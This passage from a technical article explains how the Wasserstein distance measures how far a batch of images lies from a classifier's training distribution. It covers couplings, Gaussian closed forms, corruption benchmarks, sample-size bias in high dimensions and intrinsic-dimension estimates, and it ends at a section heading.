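# Measuring how far a shifted batch of images lies from the training distribution with the Wasserstein distance

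## The measuring task and the Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one into the other. Computer scientists often call it the earth mover's distance. People who run image classifiers can use it to compare the images a deployed classifier receives with the images it was trained on.

A classifier's accuracy depends on how closely the images it receives match its training distribution. In *DC4L*, Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023) tested a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It classified 74.5% of clean images correctly, but only 31.1% of images with added Gaussian noise, averaged over five noise strengths. The classifier's output may not reveal such a drop, since machine learning systems tend to fail silently, as Rabanser, Günnemann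 and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly*.

If the new images came with correct labels, the operator could count the model's errors. In service, those labels usually don't exist or arrive too late to help. The operator does have two sets of images. One is the batch that has just come in. The other is a *reference set* of clean images, held out from training, that represents the *training distribution*, the probability distribution from which the training images came. A batch from any other distribution is a *shifted batch*. The task is to compute, from the two sets, one number that measures how far the batch lies from the training distribution.

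### Why one image is not enough

A very dark photograph may be an ordinary night scene, of which the training distribution contains a few, or a daylight scene from a failing sensor. We can't tell which from the photograph alone. Five hundred dark photographs in a row almost certainly indicate a shift, because a clean batch of that size would almost never look like that. A shift is a change in how often different images appear, so measuring it requires a batch.

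*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), a study of aerial and satellite images, divides methods into the same two families. Window-level methods compare a window of recent observations with a reference dataset, while sample-level methods score each observation separately. The study includes the Wasserstein distance among the window-level methods. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also lists it as a tool for monitoring medical AI after release.

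Collecting a batch takes time, so the approach suits shifts that last. Lin and colleagues, whose SuperStAR system corrects shifted images before they reach the classifier, argue that natural shifts usually last. For example, snow that degrades one frame is still present in the next.

### Couplings and the definition of the distance

Each image is treated as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so it is a point in 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. The distance between two images x and y is called the *ground cost*. Most work uses the Euclidean distance ‖x − y‖, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences.

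Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution behind the batch. A *coupling* γ of P and Q is a joint distribution over pairs (x, y) in which x on its own follows P and y on its own follows Q. It can be read as a transport plan, where γ(x, y) is the amount of mass moved from x to y. As *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) recounts, Gaspard Monge asked in 1781 how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort, requiring all the sand at one spot to go to one destination. Such a plan does not always exist, for example when all the mass sits at 0 and the target has half its mass at −1 and half at +1. Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 formulation allows mass to split, so a coupling always exists.

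The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest coupling:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\left(\min_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\int \|x-y\|^p\,d\gamma(x,y)\right)^{1/p}$$

Here Γ(P, Q) is the set of all couplings of P and Q. W1 is the average distance travelled. W2 is the square root of the average squared distance, which gives long moves more weight, so W2 is never smaller than W1. Both have the units of the ground cost. Both are metrics, meaning they are symmetric, equal zero only if P and Q are the same distribution, and obey the triangle inequality. The distance from P to a batch with fog and noise is therefore at most the distance from P to the batch with only fog plus the distance between the two batches.

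The definition also gives a sharper reason why one image won't do. Treat a single image x as a distribution with all its mass at one point. Only one coupling is then possible, which spreads that mass over the whole of P, and the squared cost works out as

$$W_2^2(\delta_x,P)=\|x-m\|^2+V,$$

where δ_x is the point mass at x, m is the mean of all training images and V is their total variance over all pixels. V is the same whatever the image. What remains is the distance to the mean image, which for varied photographs is a greyish blur. A photograph that has faded almost to uniform grey would thus score as *closer* to the training distribution than a crisp one. In a large batch of faded photographs this mistake disappears: the points huddle together where clean images spread out, and the transport has to pull them apart again.

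When both distributions consist of n equally weighted images, a coupling is an n-by-n table whose rows and columns each sum to 1/n. Chewi and colleagues explain that an optimal table can always take the form of a one-to-one pairing, so the Wasserstein distance between the two sets comes from the best way to pair their images. If the sets differ in size, some images have to split their mass among several partners, and the problem becomes a linear program, as Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) set out in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*.

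### One dimension: sort and pair

If each image is represented by only one number, such as its average brightness, we can easily find the best pairing by sorting both sets and matching smallest with smallest, second with second, and so on. The table compares the sorted pairing with two others for the sets {1, 2, 6} and {2, 4, 9}.

| Pairing | Distances moved | Average | Root of average square |
|---|---|---|---|
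| 1→2, 2→4, 6→9 (sorted) | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2.16 |
| 1→4, 2→2, 6→9 | 3, 0, 3 | 2 | 2.45 |
| 1→9, 2→4, 6→2 | 8, 2, 4 | 4.67 | 5.29 |

W1 is therefore 2 and W2 is √(14/3), about 2.16. The second row equals the first under W1 but is worse under W2. *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) gives the general result that sorting is optimal for every convex cost, but is guaranteed to be the unique optimum only when the cost is strictly convex, as the squared distance is. A program that computes W1 may return different pairings for the same data, but the distance will be the same.

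W1 also equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which give the share of values at or below each point. In the example, the curves differ by 1/3 from 1 to 4 and from 6 to 9, and coincide from 4 to 6. The area is therefore 1/3 × 6 = 2, as before. The sorting rule also works for sets of unequal size, with the targets filled from the smallest upward and a value's mass split where necessary.

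Nothing like this exists for whole images, because points in 3,072 dimensions have no natural order. Two other formulas do carry over.

### The dual form of W1

A function f that assigns a number to each image is *1-Lipschitz* if it never changes faster than the ground cost, that is, if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all images x and y. W1 equals the largest difference in mean that any such function can show between the two distributions:

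$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}f(y)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}f(x)\right\}$$

In the example above, f(x) = x already attains the maximum, since the means are 3 and 5.

The dual form gives a lower bound on W1 from any 1-Lipschitz function, and any coupling gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, they give the exact distance. Suppose a camera fault adds 0.1 to every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and no pixel hits the upper limit. Moving each image to its own brightened copy is a valid coupling, and every move has length 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, so W1 is at most 5.54. The average pixel value times √3,072 is a 1-Lipschitz function, and its mean also rises by 0.1 × √3,072, so W1 is at least 5.54. All the moves have equal length, so W2 is 5.54 as well.

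The same formula covers a fault that affects only some of the images. If a fraction ε of the batch comes from Q and the rest is clean, every difference in mean is multiplied by ε, and so is W1. A fault in one image out of a hundred therefore gives a hundredth of the distance that it would give if it affected the whole batch, which is another reason the method suits persistent shifts.

### The closed form for Gaussians

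Between two Gaussian distributions, W2 depends only on the means and the covariance matrices. The general formula contains matrix square roots, but it becomes simple when the two covariance matrices commute, which means that both distributions have the same principal axes. Let m_P and m_Q be the means, and let σ_i and τ_i be the standard deviations of P and Q along the i-th axis. Then

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\|m_P-m_Q\|^2+\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\tau_i)^2,$$

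where d is the number of dimensions. In one dimension this is Pythagoras' theorem, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the geometry accordingly: each Gaussian is a point in a half-plane, with its mean as one coordinate and its standard deviation as the other. If the means differ by 3 and the standard deviations by 4, W2 is 5.

Independent pixel noise fits the commuting case because noise with standard deviation s adds s² to the variance along every axis and leaves the axes unchanged, so τ_i = √(σ_i² + s²). The noise adds most to the distance along axes where clean images vary little. With s = 0.5, an axis along which clean images have a standard deviation of 1 contributes a difference of 0.12, while an axis with a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes 0.41.

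Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but the formula still gives a lower bound on W2 for them. Chewi and colleagues state in an exercise that W2 between any two distributions is at least as large as W2 between Gaussians with the same means and covariances. Any excess over this bound comes from differences that means and covariances don't capture.

### From distributions to samples

So far we have assumed that P and Q are known, but an operator has only samples, with n images in the reference set and n in the batch. The *empirical measure* P_n puts mass 1/n on each image in the reference set, and Q_n does the same for the batch. The *plug-in estimate* of the distance is W_p(P_n, Q_n), which treats the two samples as the whole distributions and uses the optimal pairing of their images. *Statistical Optimal Transport via Factored Couplings* (2018) calls it perhaps the most natural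 estimator of W_2 and certainly the most used.

Unlike some alternatives, the Wasserstein distance is useful when computed directly from samples. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability two distributions fail to share. Two sets of photographs practically never have an identical image in common, so the total variation distance between them is practically always 1, its maximum, whether the batch is clean, slightly blurred or ruined. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite in the same situation. As Weed and Bach (2017) note in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, the Wasserstein distance generally stays finite for such samples, and because it depends on how far apart the images are, it can still grow with the damage.

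From here on, n is the number of images in each set, d is the number of pixel values per image, and k is the number of dimensions left after a projection, a linear map that shortens each image's list of values. The plug-in estimate approaches the true distance as n grows, but when d is large it converges slowly and from above, so even a clean batch gets a value well over zero.

### Test sets with known shifts

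To find out whether an estimate behaves sensibly, researchers need shifts whose kind and strength they already know. Corruption benchmarks supply them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known one, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. The types fall into four groups:

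- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 corruptions, and four extra types are available for further experiments. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, so d is 3,072. For an ImageNet photograph cropped to the usual 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528.

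Because the corrupted images keep their labels, a researcher can compare the measured distance with the classifier's actual error, which an operator in the field can't do. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C files as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage, and the distance includes both. Each corrupted image also has a clean original. If the originals serve as the reference set, mildly corrupted images are matched with unusually close ones, and the estimate is lower than it would be for new photographs. A realistic test uses different originals for the batch and the reference set.

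*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, quotes the complaint that people commonly use these benchmarks to test a model as if the corruption were unknown, even when the same one recurs many times. A batch measurement makes use of that repetition.

### The decisions in order

The first choice is the ground cost, which determines which images count as close. It is computed on raw pixels by default, but can use features from a neural network instead. A larger batch size n gives a steadier estimate but takes longer to compute. The choice of solver depends on n, because finding the exact best pairing takes a lot of computation for large sets, and approximations change the value. Projecting the images to k dimensions can make them faster to compare, but may discard the directions in which the batch has moved. Judging whether the result is large or small requires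 a baseline, which is the value that a clean batch of the same size would get.

The intended use of the measured distance affects every choice in the procedure, even though that use comes last. Estimating the distance itself is the most demanding aim. Raising an alarm or ranking batches from mild to severe requires only that the values fall in the right order, and far fewer images can be enough for that. Predicting the classifier's errors is a separate aim, because a detected shift does not necessarily predict a model's error, as *Severe but Harmless* (2026) points out for monitoring in general.

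## What the distance measures between sets of images

For some shifts we can calculate the true W2 without samples or a solver, and these cases show what the distance measures. The simplest is the brightness fault of 0.1, which gives a W2 of 5.54 for 32 by 32 colour images. In general, adding the same pattern to every image gives a W2 equal to the pattern's length as a vector, whatever the pattern looks like. A bright spot that covers 41 of the 1,024 pixels and raises them by 0.5 in all three colours therefore also gives a W2 of 5.54.

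### Shifts that change each image differently

Suppose a map T turns each clean image x into an altered image T(x). Moving every image to its own altered version is a valid coupling, so W2 is at most the root mean square change. Brenier's theorem, published in 1991, gives a condition under which W2 is exactly that. If T is the gradient of a convex function, then

$$W_2^2(P,T_\sharp P)=\int\|x-T(x)\|^2\,dP(x),$$

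where T_♯P is the distribution of the altered images. In one dimension the condition means that T never reverses the order of two values, and the theorem gives back the sorting rule.

Reducing contrast meets the condition. If every image moves a fraction 1 − c of the way towards the mean image, W2 is (1 − c)√V, where V is the total variance of the clean images. A Gaussian blur that wraps around at the image edges also meets the condition.

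In *MSW*, Haouchat, Ducotterd and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to make test shifts of known size from photographs. One of their maps is a denoiser T, which replaces an image x with the image y that minimises ½‖x − y‖² + f(y), where f is a convex penalty on roughness. The denoiser removes the detail x − T(x). They prove that adding this detail to x instead, which sharpens the image, gives exactly the same W2 as removing it, so an operator can't tell from the distance whether a batch is too smooth or too sharp.

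Other maps can give a distance far smaller than the root mean square change. Mirroring every image left to right alters most pixels, but if the training distribution contains each scene and its mirror image equally often, the mirrored batch comes from the same distribution, and W2 between the two distributions is zero. W2 measures the change in the population of images, which can be small even when every image has changed a lot.

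### Why the cost of noise depends on the clean images

Noise can turn the same clean image into many different noisy ones, so it isn't a map, but we can still pair each clean image with its own noisy copy. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 moves each of the 3,072 values by 0.1 in root mean square. This coupling therefore gives a distance of 5.54, the same as for the brightness fault, but for noise that figure is only an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance.

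To see how much lower the true value can be, suppose the clean images follow a Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction. The noise raises each variance to 1.01 and each standard deviation to about 1.005. The Gaussian formula then gives a W2 of √3,072 × 0.005, or about 0.28. The optimal coupling moves each clean image half a per cent further from the mean, rather than pairing it with its own noisy copy. The moved images have the same distribution as the noisy ones.

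If the clean images instead have zero variance in 1,536 of the directions and variance 1 in the rest, each zero-variance direction contributes the full 0.1, and together they contribute 0.1 × √1,536, or about 3.9. The other half adds almost nothing. The same noise now produces a distance fourteen times as large as before, because in the zero-variance directions it gives images values that no clean image has.

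W2 also grows differently with noise in the two cases. Where the clean standard deviation σ is much larger than the noise s, the difference √(σ² + s²) − σ is about s²/(2σ), so doubling the noise to 0.2 roughly quadruples the distance, from 0.28 to 1.10. In the half-flat case, doubling the noise only doubles the distance, to 7.9.

Pixel values between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so the Gaussian with variance 1 is useful for calculation but doesn't model photographs. Photographs are probably closer to the half-flat case. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the fine differences between them vary little. Haouchat and colleagues note that natural images also vary little along colour-difference axes such as red minus green. They tested how faint a noise their own measure could detect in 500 face images of 32 by 32 pixels. When they replaced the colour-difference axes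 with the plain red, green and blue channels, the noise had to be ten times stronger to be detected. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, would tend to discard the directions where noise shows most.

### Comparison with f-divergences

An f-divergence compares two distributions by averaging a function of the ratio of their probability densities at each point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each distribution to their even mixture. Total variation is also an f-divergence. No f-divergence depends on how far apart two images are.

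The Gaussian example shows that these measures can reach their maximum for full distributions as well as for samples:

| Clean variances | Shift | W2 | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in all directions | 0.1 added to every value | 5.54 | 15.4 |
| 1 in all directions | noise of 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0 in half, 1 in half | noise of 0.1 | 3.9 | infinite |
| 0 in half, 1 in half | noise of 0.0001 | 0.0039 | infinite |

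In the last two rows, the clean images fill a flat subspace, and noise of any strength moves almost every image off it. Total variation is then 1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, their largest possible values, whether or not the noise is visible. W2 is a thousand times smaller for the invisible noise than for the visible noise.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The original GAN objective corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives the generator no direction for improvement while the distributions of generated and real images don't overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) proposed W1 instead because it decreases smoothly as the distributions approach each other.

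The f-divergences still have an advantage for some purposes. Total variation, one of these divergences, limits how much the probability of any event can change, including a classifier's mistakes. Lin and colleagues use it to bound the classifier's extra error, even though their system measures the Wasserstein distance. However, such a bound is uninformative once total variation reaches its maximum of 1.

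### Blurry batches can score closer than real ones

The figures so far concern whole distributions. The most serious objection to the pixel cost comes from experiments with finite batches. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, took random batches from CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and measured W1 from them to three fixed batches of the same size:

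- a batch that repeats the average face: 47.91
- a batch of k-medians centroids: 39.44
- another batch of real faces: higher than both

The k-medians method divides a dataset into k clusters and represents each by its geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the cluster's members. For faces, these medians are blurry. The distances are averages over 100 random batches, with k equal to the batch size, which the paper doesn't state for this experiment. Real faces had the largest measured distance, even though their true distance is zero.

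The Gaussian with variance 1 shows how this can happen. In 3,072 dimensions, a clean image lies about √3,072, or 55, from the mean. Two independent clean images lie about √(2 × 3,072), or 78, apart, because their deviations from the mean are nearly perpendicular. Choosing the best pairing between two sets of a thousand images lowers this distance by only about two. The plug-in W2 from a clean reference set is therefore about 55 for a batch that repeats the mean image, which matches the true distance, and about 76 for a fresh clean batch, whose true distance is 0. Stanczuk and colleagues ran the same comparison for W1 and found that the repeated mean measures closer than a fresh sample in more than about 15 dimensions.

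A real fault in a classifier's input images can therefore *lower* the estimate. If every image in the batch loses half its contrast, the true W2 rises from 0 to about 28, but the plug-in value for a thousand images falls from about 76 to about 61. A large enough batch removes this error, but no realistic batch is large enough when images vary in all 3,072 dimensions. Photographs vary in far fewer dimensions, so the effect on them should be weaker.

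### How much of this is due to small batches

Elnekave and Weiss (2025), in *Do WGANs Succeed Because They Minimize the Wasserstein Distance?*, separate the effect of batch size from that of the ground cost. They study generators that can produce only M different images and compare these with N training images, which lets them compute W1 exactly. They prove that when M is smaller than N, every image in an optimal set is a blend of at least N/M training images. When M equals N, the optimal set copies the training images and W1 is zero.

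The experiments support this. With 1,000 training images (white squares, handwritten digits or 64 by 64 faces) and M = 64, optimised blends had a lower W1 than 64 training images picked at random. Even with M = 10,000 and 70,000 training images, blurred blends had a lower W1 (about 7,690) than sharp images from a GAN (18,200).

So blurred images measure as closer than clean ones because there are too few images. The true distance from the training distribution to itself is zero, so no blurred distribution can be closer. The case M = N doesn't help an operator, however, because a fresh clean batch contains photographs that aren't in the reference set.

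The ground cost determines what the favoured compromise looks like. Under the pixel cost it's a blur, because an image close to many photographs at once has roughly their average pixel values. Stanczuk and colleagues blame the cost more than sampling error. They replaced W1 with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed variant that needs fewer samples. At a smoothing strength of 100, the divergence between two 500-point samples from a 20-dimensional Gaussian was already close to zero. Generators they trained on CelebA with this divergence, at strengths from 0.01 to 100, still produced blurry faces with little variety. This is weaker evidence against the pixel cost than it may seem, because heavy smoothing changes the distance itself, and they checked the sampling error on the Gaussian, not on the faces.

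### Faults of the pixel cost that more images don't cure

If a picture consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1 and so puts the shifted picture at a distance of 55.4 from the original. A plain grey picture is only 27.7 from the original. Stanczuk and colleagues show similar cases from ImageNet, in which a slightly altered photograph is further from the original than a photograph of something else is.

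These examples apply only partly to sets. If a whole batch has moved by one pixel and the training distribution already contains scenes at every position, the true W2 is close to zero, as with mirroring. The pixel cost is a bigger problem when the batch contains something new. The brightness fault and the bright spot both have a pixel cost of 5.54, but the spot might cover the object the classifier has to recognise, while a slight brightening might not affect the classifier. Increasing the batch size would not separate the two.

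### Changing the ground cost

The usual reply is that the Wasserstein distance doesn't depend on Euclidean pixel distance and accepts other ground costs. One option is to learn the cost from examples. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, start from a few known pairs, each consisting of a point before the shift and the same point after it. They average the products (x̃ − ỹ)(x̃ − ỹ)ᵀ over the pairs to get a matrix Σ, which records the directions in which points have moved. The new ground cost is

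$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^\top(I+\eta\Sigma)^{-1}(x-y)},$$

where I is the identity matrix and η ≥ 0 sets the strength of the change. With η = 0 this is the Euclidean distance. Otherwise, distances along the i-th principal direction of Σ shrink by the factor 1/√(1 + ηλ_i), where λ_i is the mean squared movement in that direction. Directions in which no example moved keep their old cost. Any solver that accepts a table of costs can use the result.

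If the examples are images before and after the brightness fault, all the movement is in one direction, with λ = 5.54², or 30.7. Setting η to 100/λ, a strength that Naumann and colleagues use for sensor data, shrinks distances in that direction by a factor of √101, so the distance for the fault falls from 5.54 to 0.55. Most of the distance for the bright spot remains, because only a small part of that change counts as overall brightening. An operator could use this to discount a shift known to be harmless. The method can't make a harmful shift stand out by increasing its distance, because the new distance never exceeds the ordinary W2.

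Naumann and colleagues built the method to recover which point moved where. They tested it on sensor readings, two-dimensional shapes and bird tracks, but not on images. In air-quality data shifted by one hour, five known pairs reduced the mean error in the predicted positions from 0.44 to 0.20. In household energy data shifted by six hours, correct pairs reduced the error from 1.82 to 1.26, but randomly rematched pairs raised it to 1.98. Correct pairs are easy to get for simulated corruptions, where each altered image has a known original, but harder for a fault in the field.

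A single matrix also works poorly for shifts that move different points in different directions. When two moon-shaped clusters were rotated by 90 degrees, the matrix reduced the error only from 1.33 to 1.06, while a nonlinear version reduced it to 0.10. Moving an image sideways is similar, because the change in pixel values depends on what the image shows.

Features from a trained neural network are the more common replacement for pixels, but they also miss some changes. Haouchat and colleagues applied two measures based on such features to their photographs with known W2. Both measures grew as the denoiser removed detail but not when the same detail was added, although the true pixel distance was the same in both cases.

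## How many images a reliable estimate needs

When images vary in many dimensions, the plug-in estimate for a clean batch stays well above zero for any number of images an operator could collect, because most new images have no close neighbour in the reference set.

### Two clean samples in 3,072 dimensions

We return to the Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 3,072 directions and draw two independent samples of 1,000 points from it. We can compute upper and lower bounds on the plug-in W2 between them without running a solver.

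Pairing the points at random gives the upper bound. The squared distance between two independent points averages 2 × 3,072 = 6,144, and the best pairing has an average squared distance no larger than a random one, so the plug-in W2 is at most about 78.4.

The lower bound comes from matching each point in the first sample to its nearest neighbour in the second, even if several points share the same neighbour. No pairing can give a smaller average distance. The squared distances from a typical point to the other sample have a mean of 6,144 and a standard deviation of √(6 × 3,072), or about 136. The smallest of 1,000 roughly normal values lies about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the smallest squared distance is about 5,700 and the nearest neighbour is about 75.5 away.

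The plug-in W2 lies between about 75.5 and 78.4. All the points are about equally far apart, because a squared distance in this space is a sum of 3,072 independent terms, and such a sum varies little relative to its size. Even the nearest of a thousand points is only 4% closer than a random one. Larger samples barely help. With a million points in each sample, the nearest neighbour is still about 74 away, and halving the plug-in value would take more than 10^500 points.

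On average, the squared plug-in value is never below the true squared distance. Averaging the optimal transport plans over all possible pairs of samples gives a valid coupling of P and Q, and the cost of that coupling is the average squared plug-in value. The true squared distance is the lowest cost of any coupling, so it can't exceed this average. Papp and Sherlock (2022) point out in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* that this bias can be severe. With one image in each set and no shift, the squared plug-in value averages twice the total variance of the data. In the Gaussian example that is 6,144 again, and going from one image to a thousand in each set removes at most about 7% of it.

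### The rate of convergence

Dudley worked out in the 1960s how fast the error shrinks as n grows. As Weed and Bach recount, he showed that the average W1 between a distribution P and a sample P_n of n points falls as n^(-1/d), if P has a density on a bounded region of d-dimensional space and d is above 2. Weed and Bach extended the result to W_p for every p ≥ 1, provided that d is above 2p. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, state the upper bound with its dependence on d written out, for values between −1 and 1:

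$$\mathbb{E}\,W_p(P_n,P)\le c_p\sqrt{d}\;n^{-1/d}\qquad(d>2p)$$

The constant c_p depends only on p, and √d comes from the length of the cube's diagonal. By the triangle inequality, the plug-in estimate between two samples is off by at most the sum of the two samples' errors, so it converges at the same rate.

The error can't fall faster than n^(-1/d) because n points can't be close to all of P's mass. Suppose P is uniform on the d-dimensional unit cube. A ball of radius r has volume proportional to r^d, so if r is a small enough multiple of n^(-1/d), the balls around the n sample points fill less than half of the cube. At least half of the mass then has to move further than r to reach any sample point. This holds for any n points, so choosing them carefully would not improve the rate.

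The upper bound comes from dividing the cube into m cells. A random sample gives some cells too much mass and others too little, and the total mismatch averages at most √(m/n). One way to transport P onto the sample is to move the surplus between cells and then rearrange the mass inside each cell. Cells of width ε number about ε^(-d), so the average distance the mass moves is of order ε + √(ε^(-d)/n). The best choice of ε gives only n^(-1/(d+2)), because this calculation assumes that every surplus moves the full width of the cube. Weed and Bach instead use nested partitions, with cells a third as wide at each level. A surplus in a small cell then only has to move within the larger cell that contains it. Adding up the distances over all levels gives n^(-1/d).

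At this rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as many images. That is 1,024 times as many for d = 10 and about 67 million times as many for d = 26.

### No other estimator does much better

Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that no estimator can avoid this problem for every pair of distributions. For any estimator, there are two distributions on the unit cube for which its average error is at least a constant times (n log n)^(-1/d), again for d above 2p. The plug-in estimate's rate is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

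The proof reduces estimation to telling two cases apart. It places m points throughout the cube, where m is a large multiple of n log n, so that neighbouring points are about m^(-1/d) apart. One distribution gives all the points equal weight. The other is either almost equal to it or differs from it by at least 1/4 in total variation, with the uneven weights assigned to points at random. A sample of n hits most points once or not at all, so it gives almost no information about their weights. As a result, the error probabilities of any test for telling the two cases apart add up to at least 0.9, compared with 1 for random guessing. But the Wasserstein distances in the two cases differ by about m^(-1/d), so an estimator accurate enough to detect that difference could tell the cases apart reliably, which no test can do.

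This is a worst-case result. The distributions in the proof differ only in a fine random pattern of weights, unlike a batch with fog or a brightness fault. Further assumptions can improve the rate. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (Hundrieser, Staudt and Munk, 2022) reviews estimators that smooth the samples first. Their rates come close to n^(-1/2) when the densities are very smooth, but they need more computation. Niles-Weed and Rigollet instead assume that the two distributions differ only within a few directions, which they call the spiked transport model.

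### Intrinsic dimension

The most useful assumption about photographs is that they don't fill pixel space. An image with random pixel values looks like static, and most changes to a photograph's pixels produce something no camera would record. The *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset is the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. If all images lie on a smooth s-dimensional surface, the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover them grows as ε^(-s), and the covering argument works with s in place of d. Weed and Bach prove that the error then falls at essentially the rate n^(-1/s), regardless of the number of pixels.

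The bias is smaller for a Gaussian with variance 1 in only 26 directions. The same two bounds put the plug-in W2 between two samples of 1,000 points at about 4.4 to 7.2, so choosing the nearest neighbour now makes a real difference. But a bias of at least 4.4 is still nearly as large as the spread of the data around their mean, √26 ≈ 5.1. A million points would lower the nearest-neighbour bound only to about 3.3.

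Real images lie near such a surface at best, so Weed and Bach suppose only that every image lies within ε of an s-dimensional set, with the largest distance between any two images set to 1. The error then falls as n^(-1/s) until n reaches (3ε)^(-s), and afterwards slows to the rate for the full dimension. For s = 26 and ε = 0.01, the change comes at more than 10^39 images, far more than any operator will collect. The error falls even faster at first if the data form tight clusters. With m clusters of radius Δ, the bound on W1 falls as √(m/n) while n is below m/(2Δ)². For a fixed camera that sees ten scenes, each forming a cluster with a radius of 1% of the largest distance, this rate would hold up to 25,000 images.

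These theorems describe how the error scales with the number of images n, but they are of little use for estimating its size. The bound for s = 26 multiplies n^(-1/26) by about 54. Since W1 can't exceed 1 on this scale, the bound is informative only above about 10^45 images.

### Published estimates for image datasets

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated s from the distances between neighbouring images. The number of points within a distance r of an image grows as r^s, so when s is large, the tenth-nearest neighbour is hardly further away than the first. Their estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios between neighbour distances and takes the inverse. Depending on the number of neighbours used, from 3 to 20, it gave 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. As a check,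 they ran it on images from a GAN with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near 10.

But ten dimensions is an easy case. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) tested the same estimator on artificial images with exactly 100 dimensions, and it returned 34 to 40. Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Given a slightly noisy image, the model's correction points straight back to the surface of clean images. The corrections for many noisy copies of one image span all the directions perpendicular to the surface, and the number of remaining directions is the intrinsic dimension. This method returned 98 and 100 on the artificial images. On MNIST, it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while the neighbour method gave 13 to 14 for the whole dataset.

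| Dimension | Dataset and method | Images needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | MNIST, neighbour distances (highest) | 8,192 times as many |
| 26 | CIFAR-10 (highest) and ImageNet (lowest), neighbour distances | 67 million times |
| 43 | ImageNet, neighbour distances (highest) | 8.8 trillion times |
| 66 | MNIST digit 1, diffusion model | 7 × 10^19 times |
| 152 | MNIST digit 9, diffusion model | 6 × 10^45 times |

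The intrinsic dimension of MNIST is still in dispute. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) also used diffusion models and found about 97 dimensions for the digits at their usual 28 by 28 pixels, but about 30 after shrinking them to 12 by 12. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) improved the neighbour method in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Their version recovers the dimension of spheres with up to 40 dimensions, which older versions underestimate, and it gives higher estimates than those versions for MNIST and CIFAR-100.

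Stanczuk and colleagues and Ong and colleagues both checked their estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension with autoencoders, networks that compress an image to B numbers and then restore it. The restoration error should stop falling once B reaches the intrinsic dimension. In the experiment by Stanczuk and colleagues, the error was still falling steeply at the neighbour method's estimate and levelled off near their own estimate of 152. Ong and colleagues tested values of B from 13 to 31 and found no improvement beyond their own estimate, which lies in that range. However, their network was much smaller and may have been unable to use more numbers.

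A low reading may matter less than it seems to when predicting how a batch measurement behaves. That behaviour depends on how quickly the nearest-neighbour distance shrinks as the sample grows, at sample sizes an operator can reach, and the neighbour method measures roughly that. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, going from a thousand points to a million lowers the nearest-neighbour distance by about 2%, which is what the rule n^(-1/d) would predict for a few hundred dimensions rather than 3,072. The diffusion method examines the surface at a much finer scale, which a batch of a thousand photographs never reaches. The lower figures still leave a reliable estimate out of reach, since collecting 67 million times as many images is also infeasible.

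### Why a shifted batch can be easier than a clean one

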